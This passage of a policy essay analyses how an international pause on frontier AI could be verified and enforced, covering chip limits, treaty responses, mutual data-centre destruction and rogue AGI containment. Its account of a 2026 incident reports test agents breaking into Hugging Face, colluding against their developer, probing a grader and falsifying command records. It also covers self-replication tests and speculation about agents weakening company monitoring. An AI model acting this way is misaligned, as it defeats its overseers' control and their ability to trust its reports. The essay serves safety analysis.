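The third concerns how to choose when nobody knows the chance that a rival is cheating. The essay uses a rule called minimax regret, which compares the worst mistake each choice could turn out to be. A state that pauses might lose everything to a secret rival. A state that cheats might get caught and suffer sanctions or a military strike, which the essay treats as a limited loss. The rule therefore favours cheating, and on this view uncertainty makes pausing more dangerous.

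The first objection is a good reason not to rely on future punishment alone, but it doesn't rule out a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a successful breakout also ends the game, and cooperation is still possible because the other country can respond before the breakout succeeds. So the second objection is the important one. The pause fails if inspectors have no chance of finding a project in time, because cheating is then worth 3.2 and complying 2.5. It can hold if they have a 32 percent chance.

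Whether inspectors can detect cheating depends on what the cheating requires. A training run on 100,000 chips looks suspicious even if inspectors can't tell what the researchers hope to learn from it, while a new idea in a researcher's notebook may not.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that the argument from regret also leaves out an outcome most advocates of a pause fear, in which a secret project succeeds and nobody can control the result. Cheating could then be the worst mistake of all. The commenter added that time spent on safety research could improve everyone's chances, and suggested checking compliance by banning very advanced chip factories and giant data centres. The essay's author agreed that these are easier to check than software, but replied that the danger lies in what a system can do, and that a breakthrough could make a dangerous system possible with much less computing.

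### Better algorithms

Estimates suggest that better algorithms make training about 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. The lower estimates are mostly based on how much computing language models need to predict text equally well. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that this amount had been halving about every eight months, or falling almost threefold each year. The highest estimates are based on how much computing later models needed to match earlier models' test scores, so they also include gains from better training data and from training on the answers of stronger models.

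If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues also use, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would fit under the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the model would fit in about 20 months.

Hidden sites also become more useful. A site can hold about ten thousand H100s before outsiders would usually find it, and that many chips need six years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight months. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

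A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers test new methods by training models, and the coalition would ration the chips for that. There would also be no new frontier models to copy. The estimates come from years when companies spent more and more on research and were free to publish or sell the results, so negotiators should not assume they would hold through a ten-year pause.

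Still, progress would not stop completely, because AI models can now do some of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using software to check the training code on monitored chips for new methods, without exposing the rest of the code. But if an approved model can do forbidden research, inspectors must also check what its users ask it to do. According to the paper, this would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored nearly all the relevant groups of chips.

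A FLOP limit on training also doesn't cover the gains developers get from using more compute at inference. According to *Beyond Training*, ways to do this include combining the answers of several models and giving a model tools so it can work as an agent. *The Closing Window* notes that if this produced a dangerous system, the coalition would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

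### Stopping the supply of training chips

If growing computing power shortens the response window, the coalition could halt that growth. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Two of them, Fithian and Holliday, told Nautilus that factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which could run existing models but would be impractical for training new ones.

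Unlike inference, training requires a chip to work backwards from each error and write new weights to memory. Designers could leave out the circuits for some of these steps. They could also build an approved model's weights into the chip so that nobody could change them.

Under the plan, factories switch to the new chips, inspectors check that the old chips aren't training anything, and owners gradually replace the old chips with new ones. People could keep using AI, and the industry could keep selling it. Scientists who needed to train models could do so openly at internationally governed sites.

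*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an earlier argument for stopping chip production, points out that ideas and code spread freely and that a data centre is much easier to conceal than a chip factory. ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines are so large that each one travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. They need mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. China has tried hard to build its own supply chain, but Fithian told Nautilus that it still depends on foreign components.

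In Gan's model, this would largely stop the window from shrinking. If neither country's computing power grew, a follower that cheated in the second year would need as long to catch up as one that cheated on the first day, so the agreement could last beyond month 18.9. It would also make the end of the pause safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, finds that growing computing power lets a laboratory make up lost time quickly after a pause. In its scenario, a 12-month pause by one laboratory reduces total risk if the pause begins early, but increases total risk if it begins after month 12.8.

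### Could it last a decade?

In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article that Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

If a dangerous successor to GPT-6 Astra needed ten times as much computing as Astra did, training it would take about a million chips for four to six months, on Fithian's estimate. If inspectors can reliably find sites with more than 10,000 chips, training would have to become 100 times more efficient before a cheater could do it in the same time at a site they might miss. It would have to become 1,000 times more efficient if the successor needed 100 times as much computing as Astra.

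| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time until a successor with 10 times Astra's computing fits on 10,000 chips | Time for one with 100 times Astra's computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 17 years |
| 3 times | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60 times | 13 months | 20 months |

On these assumptions, the pause would last a decade only if efficiency improved by less than about 1.6 times a year in the first case, or 2 times in the second. Both rates are below the low estimates of recent progress. Progress could slow that much if the coalition restricts research and few chips are available for experiments, but that would be a big drop. A cheater could also use about a tenth as many chips by running them for four years instead of five months. On the other hand, it may not be able to collect 10,000 working chips, since old ones fail and nobody would be making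 replacements.

The old chips are a serious problem at the start. In Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census. Inspectors would also have to check that the declared chips ran only approved models, which is usually called *inference verification*. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports no known prototype of this that is strong enough to slow training substantially.

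Fithian answers that the early checks can be imperfect because a cheater would need so many chips. Someone who diverts a few hundred may escape notice but can't advance the frontier. This is a fair point for the first few years. But as training becomes more efficient, inspectors would need to develop better tools before smaller violations began to matter.

Inference-only chips are also at an early stage. AI Central's *Hardwired*, which is unrelated to the proposal, describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto startup Taalas with one model's weights built in. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, roughly nine times as many as the previous fastest system, but nobody has published independent tests. The model has only 8 billion weights, so at the same density a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips working together.

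The HC1 also has some ordinary memory that can hold small sets of additional weights for adapting the model. Customers would want this feature, but it means even a hardwired model isn't completely fixed. Inspectors would need to know how much an owner could change the model with these added weights.

A more flexible inference chip would be useful for more models but might be easier to misuse. A model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, then writes its answer one token at a time, which mainly requires fast memory. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, chip companies have begun to use different hardware for the two stages but still read prompts on GPUs or other powerful processors. These processors are also good at much of the arithmetic that training requires. Designers of an inference-only chip would have to keep that computing power while reliably blocking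 the rest of the training process, even against a government that could open and alter the chip.

Inspectors would also need to watch the chip factories, because the same production line can make inference-only chips or training chips, depending on the design. A government could secretly change the design and produce forbidden chips at a declared factory. Inspectors could check for this by examining random chips from the line. That should be easier than searching a country for hidden data centres, but it would have to continue for as long as the factory operated.

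The new chips would also take time, because companies often need two years or more to design an advanced chip and make it in large numbers. If the coalition stopped making training chips immediately, AI services would have to manage with the existing stock until the new chips arrived, and some AI companies would lose money. If it let production continue, computing power would keep growing, the response window would keep shrinking, and most of Gan's 18.9 months could be gone before the hardwired pause had properly begun.

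## Answering a violation

The fifth premise is that members would respond to the violations they find. A coalition could fail at this even if its inspectors did everything well. In April 1993 the IAEA reported to the United Nations Security Council that North Korea was breaking its nuclear safeguards agreement. The inspectors were right and had found the problem early, but North Korea still tested a bomb thirteen years later.

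### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

When IAEA inspectors first arrived in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that probably held the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

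The Security Council could have ordered sanctions, but China opposed them, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor, which destroyed much of the evidence of what it had done earlier. The United States prepared sanctions and studied bombing the site. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and its artillery could reach Seoul.

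The two countries made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and the United States agreed to postpone the special inspection, which never took place. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop the programme.

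The response to a violation depends on who decides that a breach has occurred, how much proof they need, what the rules allow them to do, and whether anyone will do it. In North Korea's case in 1993, the IAEA's board had the authority to decide and good evidence, and the Security Council had the legal power to act. But no government that could have forced North Korea to comply thought doing so was worth a war. The response still included a freeze that kept the plutonium plants shut for eight years. An AI coalition might have much less time, since a cheater in Gan's model needs only 12 months at the start of the pause.

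### How much proof is enough

The MIRI draft requires "credible information" to inspect a suspected site and "credible evidence" for an attack, but defines neither term. In early 2003 the United States considered Curveball's story about mobile weapons laboratories credible enough to help justify a war.

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, of which five are cheating. Their test flags 90 percent of cheating sites and 2 percent of honest ones. On average it will flag 4.5 cheating sites and about 20 honest ones, so a flagged site has only an 18 percent chance of cheating. If the site also fails a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, that chance rises to 91 percent. The second test adds much less if the same faulty power meter can cause errors in both.

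An 18 percent chance easily justifies asking questions, and 91 percent may still be too low for a missile strike. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A government that thinks ignoring a real superintelligence project is ten times worse than attacking an innocent site should be willing to attack once the chance of guilt passes 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If it thinks attacking an innocent site is four times worse, it should wait for 80 percent. (This simple calculation assumes that attacking a guilty site works and has no other costs.)

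Two governments could therefore agree on how likely a violation is and still disagree about whether to attack, because the one more afraid of superintelligence would need less proof. If one founder is convinced of the danger and the other only has doubts, as MIRI thinks plausible, they would disagree from the start.

### From a question to an air strike

The possible responses below run roughly from the mildest to the most forceful.

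| Response | What the MIRI draft provides | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within 5 days | Members |
| Special inspection | Access within 24 hours, if the Executive Council agrees | Members |
| Suspension of benefits | More monitoring, tighter limits or surrender of chips | Members |
| Chip and trade sanctions | Export controls, trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans | Members and outsiders |
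| Resumed development by the others | Nothing | Nobody |
| Sabotage | Cyberattacks on AI projects | Anyone, including a state that has left |
| Military attack | Seizure or destruction of chips and data centres | Anyone, including a state that has left |

The inspected country and the country requesting a special inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. While the team waits to enter, officials from another member could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 special inspections a year.

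The mildest responses are easy but slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member ten days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues shorten this to five because AI moves quickly, and they say even that may be too long. Sanctions take much longer to work, and cutting off the supply of new chips does little to stop a project that has already hidden the chips it needs.

Scher and colleagues leave out resumed development because their aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But they acknowledge that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a rival's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Gan's model shows that a threat to restart may not be credible if a race would be disastrous for the country making it.

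The draft calls sabotage and military attack "Protective Actions". Any member could take them on credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to use no more force than necessary, avoid harming civilians where practical, and publicly explain what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not take territory or use the threat as an excuse to change a government. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

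If the suspect is the United States or China, the responses in the middle of the table may be unavailable, because a founder can veto inspections and presumably also a formal finding against itself. The other founder could still impose its own sanctions or attack without the Council's approval, so in the most dangerous case the draft makes bombing a data centre easier than inspecting it, which the suspect can veto.

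Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. They spell out the threat because they think it will deter better if everyone understands it, and because written rules can limit its abuse. That is sensible, but the draft also has members promise not to retaliate for a proper Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. A government that has just lost a data centre to foreign missiles may not feel bound by that promise, especially if it denies having broken the rules.

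Their precedents also don't settle whether anyone would attack a great power. They cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they bombed China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a small arsenal.

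### Mutually assured compute destruction

Scher and colleagues mention some less violent options that they leave out of their draft. The United States and China could build switches into each other's data centres, or put the data centres in third countries. Plan A relies on both ideas for what AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo explained it to 80,000 Hours in July 2026. It would work like this:

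1. The two countries make their deal and keep building data centres. Each side leaves the other the ability to destroy the new ones.
2. New American chips work only while they keep receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips need a code from the United States.
3. In case someone finds a way around the codes, the United States also builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in a country such as Canada.
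4. If one side does something dangerous, the other complains, bargains and threatens ordinary penalties such as tariffs.
5. If that fails and the danger is great enough, the threatened side stops sending codes or sends troops to seize the data centres. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands.
6. The other side does the same in return. Both are left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

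The purpose is to undo the growth in computing power that makes a late breakout fast. Kokotajlo suggests that a country that was a year from superintelligence when it signed in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates an even shorter time. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building better AI) about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 15 hours in 2040.

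Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to be very expensive for both sides, so that nobody threatens it over a trade dispute. He also wants it to be nearly bloodless. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia, that could start a world war, whereas destroying a data centre in Mongolia might not.

Forethought, a research group studying the transition to advanced AI, doubts the threat would work. A country might not notice a violation for several days, and by then the explosion could be over. The cheater might also have disabled the switches or sent troops to guard its data centres. Forethought suggests banning the owner's armed forces from the host country. A third AI power would complicate matters. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could not stop Europe without China's help.

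The greatest worry it raises is that the victim would choose not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because each country refrains from attacking to avoid being attacked in return. Under Plan A, China would have the same reason to leave American data centres alone after an American violation, since it would otherwise lose its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the United States could quickly rebuild. And the cheater could copy its new model to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed.

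Destruction would also affect the two sides unequally. According to Forethought, by 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power in Plan A and China 20 percent. The computing power protected from destruction would follow the older split, with 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. If China used its switch, the United States would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China might use it to gain an advantage if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. A government would have to consider these effects as well as whether its rival had broken the rules.

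Kokotajlo admits that other countries might not carry out their threats against a violator. He imagines a new American president who is keen on AI, and companies that claim they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced, but think things will probably be fine. They don't want to wreck their economies over a danger that may not exist, so they let the United States go ahead.

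Kokotajlo argues that this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem, and other governments would have stopped the project if they had been frightened enough. The second reason is weaker because it assumes that governments' fear would match the real danger, and he says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

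Forethought would start by limiting new data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software, so there would be less computing power to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers Plan A partly because a country can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also make it easier to use safer but less efficient AI designs. But Forethought's version has a clear advantage for enforcement, because it would still leave governments some time to react if their threats failed.

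### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would see a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the attempt. It might begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. In their view, no state would gain by trying to dominate, because every state would expect this response.

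MAIM needs no treaty, inspectors or agreed limit. Its proposers think it already describes the AI powers' situation, because data centres are hard to protect and AI companies are easy to spy on. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls Plan A's compute destruction a version of MAIM, and both rely on the threat of wrecking a rival's AI. Under Plan A, each country agrees in advance to make its new data centres easy to destroy, and whoever destroys the other's expects to lose its own. Under MAIM, the attacker uses its own spies, hackers and missiles, and hopes to keep its data centres. The attacker can also target a single training run or a secret site, which Plan A's switches cannot do.

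Critics object that governments may not recognise a dangerous project in time, because training a superintelligence could look much like training the next commercial model. A state that waited for certainty might act too late. Defenders reply that a threat can work without a precise line, because a government unsure where the line is has reason to stay well away from it. That may be true of a cautious government, but a bolder one might keep advancing in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

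MAIM also gives countries reasons to bury, scatter and hide their data centres, which would make a later pause harder to verify. The MIRI draft forbids members from hiding their work from one another's satellites and other means of surveillance. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them.

The most serious objection is that an attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. They also want countries to make clear which AI projects are harmless, possibly through inspections. These precautions are useful, but together they begin to resemble the treaty that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

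### A deal without a judge

Plan A has a detailed scheme for destroying computers but no procedure for deciding when to use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* uses a dispute from the scenario to illustrate this problem. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Such AI could be very valuable, but regulators test models before release, and those tests would mean little if a model could learn new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

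The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". An agreement normally limits what the parties can fight about. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, agreed to take disputes to panels so that the stronger country would not always win. Governments may refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes will be settled. The critic suspects that AI Futures Project left out a procedure for settling them because nobody can design one that both powers would accept. If the two have equal votes, they can deadlock, and neither wants to give a third country the deciding vote.

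One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. He thinks that until someone has one, openness and the threat of destruction are a big improvement on having neither. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence also depends on a clear signal. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it can. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who usually disagree. If a government doubts that such a warning would ever trigger the switch, it may start to worry that its rival will use the switch for some other reason.

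A clear warning could also fail if the people who receive it have reasons to ignore it. The possible failures listed in Plan A include cases in which the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies or leaders approve a weak safety argument because they want to believe it. Kokotajlo proposes publishing the evidence. A company's rivals would then be eager to point out its mistakes, much as opposing lawyers do in court. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate, and publication alone wouldn't provide a judge to weigh their claims.

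Better lie detection might eventually help. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes its prediction that cheaters will need an excuse for refusing to prove their innocence. But the review notes that AI will be of little use for enforcement when the deal begins.

### Missing chip-hours at a declared site

In the earlier example, inspectors cannot account for 10 percent of the chip-hours at a declared site with 10,000 H100s. Nobody should bomb a data centre or shut down two economies over what may be a measurement error. Plan A's switches and the later stages of MAIM are therefore irrelevant here. Secret sabotage would be possible, but it might punish an innocent company and destroy the records that could clear it.

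The MIRI draft is better suited to this case. The other side could demand an explanation within five days, but in that time the site could perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, twice the draft's ceiling for training a new model. The best immediate response is therefore to switch the chips off, as the draft requires when inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. This would cost about $480,000 a day in lost rent, which the coalition could refund if the company turned out to be innocent.

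Governments could agree in advance on the size of the gap that triggers a shutdown. This would make it harder for officials to explain away one suspicious reading after another. But if the trigger were too low, honest companies would keep losing days of work, and if it were public, a cheater could stay just below it. Full audits of randomly chosen sites with smaller gaps might help.

### A secret project in a nuclear-armed state

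Suppose a defector brings documents and photographs showing that a nuclear-armed member has hidden 100,000 H100s under a mountain, and other members' satellites confirm that the site exists. Running at half speed, the chips would reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about eight months. The main difficulty would then be stopping the violation rather than proving it. If the member is a founder, it would veto an inspection, and sanctions alone might take years to change its mind.

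Plan A's switches could not stop this project directly, because hidden older chips would not need the rival's codes. The other side could threaten to destroy the declared data centres unless the government opened the mountain. This threat would be much stronger than tariffs and safer than an air strike. But Plan A's main defence against a covert project is that monitored projects stay ahead of it. If the threat failed and both sides used their switches, they would destroy most of that lead and leave the covert project running.

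This would be especially dangerous for China. If the secret project were American, China would have only its small protected stock of older chips, while the United States would have ten times as many, plus those under the mountain. If the secret project were Chinese, the United States could more easily bear the consequences of using the switch, so its threat to do so would be more credible.

MAIM would allow a direct attack on the mountain. Malware might reach it through a supplier or an employee, and saboteurs could cut its electricity. Sabotage is the most promising kind of force, since the attacker could deny responsibility and the victim might prefer to stay quiet about an illegal project. It could give diplomats several more months. If it failed, leaders would have to choose between accepting the project and bombing a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They might bomb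 it if they were convinced the project would kill everyone. But the 1994 crisis with North Korea suggests that they would look hard for another way out, since leaders did so then against a much weaker opponent.

### A false alarm during a crisis

Suppose instead that American and Chinese warships are confronting each other near Taiwan when the monitors in several Chinese-owned data centres stop reporting. The cause is a damaged undersea cable, but in Washington it looks as if China is preparing a breakout. Kokotajlo lists a loss of transparency and a war over Taiwan among the events that could end the deal, so officials would be expecting something like this.

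In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman warns that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to attack first or destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear submarines can survive a surprise attack, so a president can wait before retaliating. With Plan A's data centres, a government that waited might find its rival had disabled the switches or moved troops in.

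In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. Ground radar soon confirmed that no missiles were coming. An AI alarm might leave more time to think, at least at first, but radar could not show that a suspected training run had never happened, so inspectors would have to visit the site. If a government used the full five days to explain itself and another day to open the site, inspectors would arrive after six days at the earliest. By Forethought's figures, six days is almost half the length of an intelligence explosion in 2033 and about ten times the length of one in 2040.

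To make the threat of destruction more credible, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb the data centres after a violation, without human approval. This might overcome a government's hesitation, but in this crisis hesitation prevents a disaster, and an automatic system might treat the broken cable as a violation. If the codes that keep the chips running travelled through the same cable, the damage could also shut down the data centres before anyone had made a decision. The chips would therefore need to keep working for some time without a new code.

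Beginning with a temporary shutdown would be safer. A government could withhold its codes for two days while inspectors visited, then resume sending them if the inspectors found nothing. But governments would be more tempted to use such a mild and reversible penalty in disputes over tariffs, which is why Kokotajlo wants the switch to be so destructive.

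## Rogue AGI as a common enemy

The sixth premise is that the coalition can also handle threats that no member controls, such as an AGI that has escaped everyone's control (a rogue AGI). Nobody has seen one, so the case for fighting it together rests on arguments, crisis exercises and recent events involving weaker systems.

Governments could mistake several other things for a rogue AGI, and each calls for a different response.

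| | Who wants it to keep running? | Can its owner stop it? | What can other states do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AGI | Nobody responsible for it | No | Contain it, preferably with help from the state where it began |
| Covert project | The state or company hiding it | Yes | Inspect, bargain and threaten |
| A state's AI weapon | The state that launched it | Usually | Deter the state or retaliate |
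| Agents that exceed their instructions | Nobody, though the developer wants the assigned task done | Yes, once it notices | Warn the developer and demand better safeguards |

One kind of threat can turn into another. The developers of a covert project may lose control of their AI, and a weapon may keep spreading after its owner orders it to stop. A government could also launch an attack and call it an accident.

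### Why rivals might work together

A state that controlled an AGI could use it against its rivals, but a rogue AGI would give no state that advantage. It could be as dangerous to the country that built it as to anyone else. Because it could move between computers across borders, no country could contain it alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all states. MIRI compares the situation to June 1941, when Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

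A state may believe it can control an AI that other states call rogue. Those states would want a very powerful AI stopped even if its owner controlled it, because it would still threaten them. The owner would want it stopped only if it was out of control. The owner would also know the most about the AI and have the strongest motive to be optimistic. The owner's engineers might ask for two more days to fix the problem, and the other governments could not tell whether the fix would work.

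Admitting the problem could also hurt a government. The MIRI draft forbids anyone to build such a system, so reporting a rogue AGI would often mean confessing to a violation. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention requiring states to report such accidents quickly. An AI coalition could adopt a similar rule and promise milder penalties to members that report early. This would encourage confessions but also make cheating slightly less risky.

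Unlike Chernobyl's radiation, a rogue AGI might also be able to bargain. It could offer a government military secrets or help against a rival in return for safe servers. MIRI's list of alliances includes the Holy League, in which Venice and Spain fought the Ottoman Empire from 1571. Venice made a separate peace after two years. A weak or desperate government might likewise make its own deal with a rogue AGI, especially if it thought another government would accept the offer first.

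Countries' common interest in stopping a rogue AI is strongest once it is visibly attacking several of them and nobody claims to control it. But its owner has the most reason to stay quiet in the first hours, when the AI would be easiest to stop.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other, an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, did most of the damage.

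METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several computer clusters in less than 13 hours.

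The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises have this flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check their methods. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

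Some of METR's findings are worrying for anyone planning to contain an AGI. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified commands, so the record showed one action while the agent performed another. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests aimed at the grader, not at human investigators.

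This was still not a rogue AGI. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but OpenAI could stop them. Much of the attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI halted the tests on July 20 and had shut down nearly all work with the experimental model and related models by July 23, though it found one more version on July 29. The agents were very good at hacking, but the incident did not show that they could match people across most intellectual work or survive a determined effort to remove them.

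In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators but writing for herself, says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. She expects that within six months, frontier agents will probably be able to run copies of themselves secretly inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group. She also notes that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or plan far ahead. Still, the incident is good evidence that large groups of agents can cooperate in ways their developer forbids.

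The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out.

The weeks before the attack support the objection that owners are slow to accept they have lost control. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using an internal system to exchange messages. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on July 4, the company took the affected system offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents found a new way to communicate. OpenAI underestimated the problem twice, even though it had no rival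 to fear and no treaty violation to hide.

### Tests of self-replication

To escape its owner for long, an AI would probably have to copy itself to computers the owner could not switch off. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on tasks this would require, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. The best models' success rate rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

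In these tests, testers asked the models to do the tasks in controlled settings. The results measure ability and provide little evidence about whether a model would try to escape on its own. A real escape would also require a model to complete several steps in a row while people tried to stop it. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, an attempt would have a 13 percent chance of succeeding. Ten attempts would have a 75 percent chance of at least one success, although the early failures might alert the defenders.

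The speed of improvement matters more for a coalition than the current score. A pause would slow improvement, but developers could still build better tools around existing models, so members should repeat these tests on approved systems during the pause.

### What a coalition could do in an emergency

The first step would be to warn the other members and send them a sample of the AI so they could search their networks for it. The United States and China might send such a warning through their planned incident channel. Members could then cut power to the affected servers, suspend the accounts and payments the AI was using, and disconnect infected networks.

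They would also have to restore damaged systems from clean backups and replace passwords and digital keys. Otherwise, even if they deleted every copy of an AI, another AI could use the tools it left behind. On July 19, for example, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal OpenAI system.

A pause would make this easier, because a large AI needs a lot of hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a terabyte-sized model would need at least 13 of them. If nearly all AI chips were in declared sites, members would know where to look and whom to call.

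The MIRI draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, which is enough to hold one copy of a rogue AGI. The 300,000 H100-equivalents that Plan A's investigators might miss could hold more than 18,000 copies. A smaller model would need fewer chips. The rules would limit how much computing power a rogue AGI could gather in one place, but they could not guarantee that members had found every copy.

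The coalition would also have little time to act. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours, while the MIRI draft gives a member 36 hours just to acknowledge a question about a possible violation. In an emergency, data centre staff would need authority to disconnect the centre without waiting for a council to meet. They would sometimes do so unnecessarily, but the coalition could reimburse the lost rent.

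### If one country acted alone

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, shows how much worse the choices become without partners. It examines three actions that the United States might take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect against an AI that had already spread and threatened catastrophe.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres often resemble such buildings. The electricity grid would probably be damaged more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also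 think they were under attack and fire back.

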